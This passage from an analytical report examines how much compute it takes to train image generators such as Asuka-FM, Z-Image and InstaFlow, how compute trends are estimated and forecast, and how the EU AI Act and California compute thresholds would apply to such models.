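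The team trained a second model on real images alone to see what the synthetic ones contributed. Its FID (12.72 compared with 12.66) and GenEval score were almost the same as the first model's. But GPT-4o, which the team used in place of human judges, picked the model trained with synthetic data in 63% of comparisons on one set of prompts and the other model in 21%. On a second set, it picked them in 40% and 21% of comparisons.

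Training on the synthetic images therefore improved the pictures in ways that did not show up in the FID or GenEval scores. A team without an existing generator could repeat the $1,890 run on real images, but would get a worse model.

### A week on a gaming card

Of the 2026 runs with a full breakdown, the cheapest produced *Asuka-FM*, a model with 206 million weights. Training took 149 hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming card, and encoding the images in advance took another 12 hours. Renting the card for all 161 hours would cost $53. The total equals about 3.5 A100-days, whether converted by peak speed or by memory bandwidth.

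Asuka-FM also drops 75% of an image's tokens, but only in the middle nine of its 13 blocks. This made training at 512 pixels 1.67 times as fast, but the model's GenEval score fell from 0.588 to 0.480 during this faster stage. Another 41 hours of training with all the tokens raised it to 0.609.

The GPU ran at an unusually high share of its peak speed, 65% by the standard count and 76% including operations it repeated to save memory. Training on one GPU avoids waiting for other machines, and the team had loaded the small encoded images into the computer's main memory in advance.

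Asuka-FM was trained on only 625,000 images, each used about 135 times. Results from Zeng's team suggest that this much repetition may do little harm. When they cut a varied collection from 88 million images to 1.1 million, each image was used about 230 times, but the model's DPG-Bench score fell only from 85.6 to 84.7. Its score on a test of writing text in images fell more, from 0.384 to 0.349.

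At least three-fifths of Asuka-FM's training images came from FLUX, Midjourney and OpenAI's image generator, and a language model with 30 billion weights wrote the captions. The $53 therefore paid for a small model trained largely on the output of much bigger models.

*Asuka-FM* lists several other runs that used little compute. Looped-DiT, with 260 million weights, took 576 H100-hours, or 40 to 76 A100-days. PixelGen-XXL, with 1.1 billion weights, took 1,152 H800-hours, or 80 to 152 A100-days. Their GenEval scores are much higher, at 0.874 and 0.790, but both teams used the 60,000 fine-tuning examples that Zeng and colleagues warn about.

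### The falling cost of a fixed quality

The cost of reaching a given quality and the cost of the best available model can move in opposite directions. For the first, GenEval offers a rough comparison across four years:

| Model | Year | A100-days | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 6,250 | 0.43 |
| PixArt-α | 2023 | 332–753 | 0.48 |
| MicroDiT | 2024 | 52 | 0.46 |
| Asuka-FM | 2026 | 3.5 | 0.61 |

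The GPU time fell by a factor of about 1,800, or roughly sixfold a year. The downward trend is clear, but the rate is based on four models and one test. Starting from Stable Diffusion also makes the fall look larger, because that model used its chips so inefficiently. Measured in operations, the fall from Stable Diffusion to Asuka-FM is a factor of roughly 90 to 200.

The later models also benefited from resources that Stable Diffusion's developers didn't have in 2022, including synthetic images and captions from much better models. Part of the computation has therefore moved to other organisations.

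There is some evidence of the same trend at higher quality. SeFi-Image came seven months after Z-Image and took between an eighth and a quarter as many A100-days, with similar scores on several tests. But SeFi-Image's developers chose the tests, and nobody has compared the two models in a large independent study with human judges.

Equal GenEval scores are also becoming a poor indication of equal quality. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites a method that raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score to 0.95 with about 90 H100-hours (less than four GPU-days) of extra training. The method reached a higher score than any of the new models above with so little compute because it trains an existing generator on the kind of prompt that the test contains.

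### The cost of the best model

The published figures don't show whether the best image generators are taking more compute to train over time. The highest figures from 2022 and 2023 are rough estimates of about 42,000 A100-days for DALL·E 2 and 60,000 for RAPHAEL. The 2025 figure for Z-Image, 22,000 to 41,000 A100-days, is no higher.

Z-Image presents low cost as one of its main achievements, as do Lens and SeFi-Image. Developers have more reason to publish a GPU total when it is low, so the available figures probably understate what the leading companies use.

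Model sizes suggest that the leading generators need increasing amounts of compute to train. *Z-Image* lists open rivals with 20 billion weights (Qwen-Image), 32 billion (FLUX.2) and 80 billion (HunyuanImage 3.0). Stable Diffusion's main network has less than 1 billion. Size is only weak evidence, though, since a larger model may train on fewer images. HunyuanImage 3.0 also uses only some of its weights for each token, which reduces the compute per example.

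### Image generators beside language models

Even the most expensive image generators with published costs are small beside the largest language models. Training a language model with 10²⁶ operations, a scale that the largest runs have reached, would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{86{,}400\times(312\times10^{12})\times0.4}\approx9.3\ \text{million A100-days}$$

at 40% of the A100's BF16 peak. This is about 1,500 times as much GPU time as Stable Diffusion took. In operations, the gap is even wider, at 9,000 to 20,000 times, because Stable Diffusion's chips ran so far below their peak.

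Training Z-Image took 314,000 H800-hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to about 4.5 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 1/220 of 10²⁶. Smaller language models need less. EngGPT2, for example, took 5.7 × 10²² operations, about an eighth of the Z-Image estimate.

Image generators increasingly use language models, so the two are less separate than the comparison implies. By default, GPT-5.5 rewrites the user's request, and Lens then uses GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion weights, to turn the prompt into numbers. The 192,000 A100-hours exclude the training of both language models, although training either one may have taken far more compute than training Lens.

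Other systems handle text and images in a single network. Janus-Pro and BAGEL are open examples, and Google built Nano Banana Pro on its language model Gemini 3 Pro. Such a model can use what it learned from text to plan a picture, so its GPU-days don't divide naturally between text and image generation.

Suppose a company trains a language model for 1 million A100-days, then trains it for another 20,000 to make images. If the language model would have existed anyway, the image generator took 20,000 A100-days. A competitor without a language model would need 1.02 million A100-days to build the same system. Comparing either figure with Stable Diffusion's 6,250 A100-days would be misleading without saying which one it is.

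## Why do forecasters and regulators need these figures?

Forecasters use compute figures to estimate how fast AI training is growing. Regulators use them to decide which developers have extra legal duties. Both groups measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), so someone must first convert a paper's GPU-days to FLOP.

### From one estimate to a growth rate

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models. Where a developer has published enough detail, its researchers estimate the training compute, either by counting operations or from GPU time. Each estimate becomes one point on a chart of compute against release date, and the researchers fit a line through the points:

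$$\log_{10}C=a+b\,t$$

Here $C$ is the training compute and $t$ is the release date in years, so compute grows by a factor of $10^b$ each year.

By this method, the training compute of frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by compute when released, has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with an 80% range of 3.7 to 4.6. The number of chips grew about 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and chip speed 1.4-fold. These multiply to less than 4.2 because some details are missing for some models. GPU-days are chips multiplied by time, so they grew only about 2.6-fold a year. A forecaster who tracked GPU-days alone would miss the contribution of faster chips.

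Costs grow more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more operations every year. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of training frontier models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Starting from $40 million for GPT-4, they projected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists more recent estimates, from November 2026, that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These estimates cover each company's total compute spending rather than the cost of a single training run, so they can't be used to test the projection.

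Forecasters then use growth rates to estimate how many large models there will be. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and training time, with compute growing 4.6-fold a year. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that of the largest roughly as it was in the past. On current trends, this gives about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 under pessimistic assumptions and 528 under optimistic ones.

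Image generators have little influence on these trends, so the 4.2-fold rate mostly describes language models. Few image generators are among the ten largest models of their time, although OpenAI's first DALL·E appears in the charts by Cottier's team. Epoch AI's frontier analysis also excludes models fine-tuned from an existing one, which would rule out InstaFlow even if it were large enough.

### How errors affect the trend

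A single compute estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are random, they largely cancel out. Suppose 63 models are spread evenly over six years and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of two, which is 0.30 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The resulting error in the slope is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}=\frac{0.30}{1.73\times\sqrt{63}}\approx0.022$$

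where $\sigma$ is the typical error, $s$ is the standard deviation of the release dates in years and $n$ is the number of models. Since $10^{0.022}$ is 1.05, a true growth rate of 4.2 would typically come out between 4.0 and 4.4.

An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. If every estimate is three times too high, the trend line on a logarithmic scale moves up but keeps its slope.

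Drift in the estimates is more harmful. Suppose they are correct at the start but gradually become too low, reaching half the true value after six years. The slope then falls by $0.30/6=0.05$, and growth of 4.2-fold a year looks like 3.7-fold. Over five years, a 1,300-fold increase would look like a 730-fold one. Quadrupling the number of models would halve the random error but would not reduce the drift.

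Utilisation could cause a drift of this size. Epoch AI has utilisation figures for only 22 of its frontier models, and they suggest a rise of about 1.1-fold a year. At that rate, anyone who assumed constant utilisation over six years would miss a 1.8-fold increase.

Estimates of how fast training compute is growing depend on the method used. Stable Diffusion and Z-Image, two image generators, came out a little over three years apart. If both trained at 40% utilisation, training compute grew about 1.8-fold a year between them. But Stable Diffusion's chips probably ran at only 3–7% of their peak, and using its counted operations instead raises the growth estimate to three- to fourfold a year. Two models can't establish a trend, but a database that used assumed utilisation for early models and counted operations for later ones would have the same problem.

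The choice of models also affects estimates of growth. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI used about 15 models and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 and found a doubling time closer to six months, or fourfold a year. Random twofold errors in 15 estimates would be far too small to explain that gap. Epoch AI concluded that analyses based on the earlier work were biased towards rapid developments.

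Falling disclosure could bias the forecasting models in the other direction. If the developers of the largest AI models stop publishing details, the highest data points for recent years will be missing and the trend line will flatten. In 2023, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 44 of 70 notable new base models. But since 2010, the number of models with estimates has grown by 18% a year, faster than the 12% for all notable models.

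The gap is most serious among leading companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, found that among developers of reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering), only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute.

### Separating scale from better methods

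A new model may be better because its developers used more compute or because they used it more efficiently. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can compare two methods at the same compute or find how much compute each needs to reach the same quality.

Liu and colleagues' pilot is an example of the first approach. Distillation took nearly the same compute with and without reflow, so the better FID with reflow came from the method. Without the compute figures, a reader couldn't rule out longer training as the cause.

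GPU-days alone aren't enough for the second approach. GPU time fell 1,800-fold from Stable Diffusion to Asuka-FM, but a factor of 9 to 20 of that came from keeping the chips busier, not from needing fewer operations. Some of the rest came from training on the output of larger models.

### Training costs and running costs

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a model on the test questions, so it can't be compared directly with the fall in training compute.

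The rate also varies widely between tests. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of language model prices, cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold drop a year on one set of maths problems and a 3.2-fold drop a year on another.

Developers can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. InstaFlow generates an image almost ten times as fast as Stable Diffusion, but it took another 199 A100-days of computation to develop. Forecasters need the running cost to estimate how many people will be able to use a capability, while training compute is more relevant to how many organisations could build the model themselves.

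### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should decide whether the rules apply to them. The two thresholds are:

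| Training compute | A100-days at 40% utilisation | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP | 9,300 | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose if it generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 930,000 | The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which adds duties such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents |

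The Commission included text-to-image models because they can produce many kinds of picture, although it considers their abilities narrower than those of language models. A model that can only enlarge or repair images doesn't qualify, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. Depending on what it can do, a model may also qualify below the lower threshold or fail to qualify above it.

Developers may count operations from the model's structure or use the hardware method. The hardware method multiplies GPU time by peak speed and utilisation, as Epoch AI does. Developers should aim for an estimate within 30% of the true figure and must document their assumptions. They count every operation equally, whatever the number format.

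One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed image generator that took 200,000 A100-hours. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 10²³ operations, which is at the lower threshold. At Stable Diffusion's utilisation of 3–7%, it would be only 0.6 to 1.5 × 10²². Whether a model appears to meet the legal criterion can therefore depend on the utilisation assumed.

The next table applies the hardware method to models with published GPU time. The last column gives the utilisation at which each model would reach 10²³ operations.

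| Model | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Utilisation needed to reach 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 4.5 × 10²³ | 9% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (video) | 1.4 × 10²³ | 28% |
| Lens | 8.6 × 10²² | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion | 6.7 × 10²² | 59% |
| SeFi-Image | 5.6 × 10²² | 71% |
| InstaFlow-0.9B | 2.1 × 10²¹ | Impossible |

Z-Image is almost certainly above the lower threshold. Lens is too close to that threshold to classify without measuring its utilisation. None of these models comes near 10²⁵.

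### What developers have to count

The European Commission defines training compute differently for each threshold. For the lower one, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, while for the higher one they count nearly all compute that improved the model's capabilities.

The compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold but not the 10²³ one. Developers must include the compute for images they generated and then discarded, so if they made 100 and trained on the best ten, all 100 count. Synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt.

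Developers can leave out failed experiments that only taught them what to avoid, tests of the finished model, and operations that the chips repeated to save memory. For Asuka-FM, leaving out the repeated operations would mean using the standard utilisation of 65% instead of the 76% that includes them.

If developers start from another model's weights, the compute that produced those weights counts towards the higher threshold, but the other model's training doesn't count if they used it only as a teacher for distillation.

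### Applying the rules to InstaFlow

Liu and colleagues used 199 A100-days for InstaFlow-0.9B. For the lower threshold, they would count 183 of these and leave out the 16 spent generating noise-image pairs. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, those 183 A100-days would amount to about 5 × 10²¹ operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

For the higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the compute used to generate the pairs counts unless the team made the pairs public. Stable Diffusion's 6,250 A100-days also count, because the team started from its weights. The total is about 6,450 A100-days, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations at 40% utilisation, which is 0.7% of the threshold. If the student had started from random weights, Stable Diffusion would have been only a teacher, and the total would have been 199 A100-days plus the extra compute needed for the slower training.

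The Commission also treats people who modify somebody else's general-purpose model as providers of a new model, but normally only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. A third of Stable Diffusion's would be about 2,080 A100-days, over ten times what InstaFlow took. By these criteria, InstaFlow wouldn't give its developers any duties as providers of a general-purpose model.

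Open-Sora 2.0 is a closer case. Its developers started from FLUX.1, whose training compute has only been roughly guessed. When a modifier can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk. Open-Sora's training would exceed the smaller limit at any utilisation above about 9%. If FLUX.1 counts as general-purpose, Open-Sora's developers would probably have duties for their modification if they offer it in the EU.

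### Changes since 2025

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement with fines starts on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

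Governments have pressed for a higher systemic-risk threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to reduce the burden on local companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it still hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026.

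The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, mainly postpones rules for high-risk AI systems, bans certain sexual deepfakes and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. The summary published with it lists no change to the compute threshold.

### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

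The California law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but unlike the Commission's guidelines, it has no detailed rules for synthetic data or distillation. The difference doesn't matter for InstaFlow because its total is less than a thousandth of the threshold, even including Stable Diffusion.

### The case for reporting compute

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to publish their compute use routinely. It argues that this would help people separate the effects of scale from those of new algorithms, forecast new capabilities and design regulation.

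Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training compute secret. For many models, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a rival who knows the compute and the number of weights can work out how much data the developers used. For example, if a company disclosed that it had used 1.8 × 10²³ operations to train a model with 6 billion weights, a rival could infer that the training data came to about 5 trillion tokens, or 20 billion images at 256 tokens each. A rival who also knew the type of chip would have a good idea of the budget.

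Publishing rounded figures would be a reasonable compromise. Forecasters don't need an exact number from each company, because random twofold errors barely affect a growth rate. Rounding would also hide some of the detail that rivals want.

Regulators need more precision when a model is near a threshold, but they don't need the figure to be public. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their computational resources and give the information to the EU's AI Office on request. Many open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk. This protects trade secrets but gives outside forecasters no new data.

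### Is training compute a good measure of capability?

Erben and colleagues consider training compute the best available way to identify potentially powerful models before release. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it is high mainly for models from organisations with large budgets.

Erben's team warns that compute from the main training run has become a weaker guide to capability. Developers can improve a model by letting it do more computation when it answers, or by training it on data from other models. The team therefore recommends using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

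Regulators who want a compute threshold to cover only the leading models have to raise it as more developers pass it. But better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so regulators worried about that capability would have to lower the threshold.

Distillation makes the second aim especially difficult. InstaFlow took about 3% as much GPU time as its teacher. At the same ratio, distilling a language model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations into a student with new weights would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even if the student kept most of the teacher's abilities. The student may lose some quality, as InstaFlow's FID was worse than its teacher's. But powerful capabilities spread to small models quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU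 trail the frontier by a year or less.

The EU rules partly address this. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute. It also treats later development by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle, which could cover a company's own distilled versions. A student model made by another company is harder to identify, because the Commission would have to notice what the model can do.
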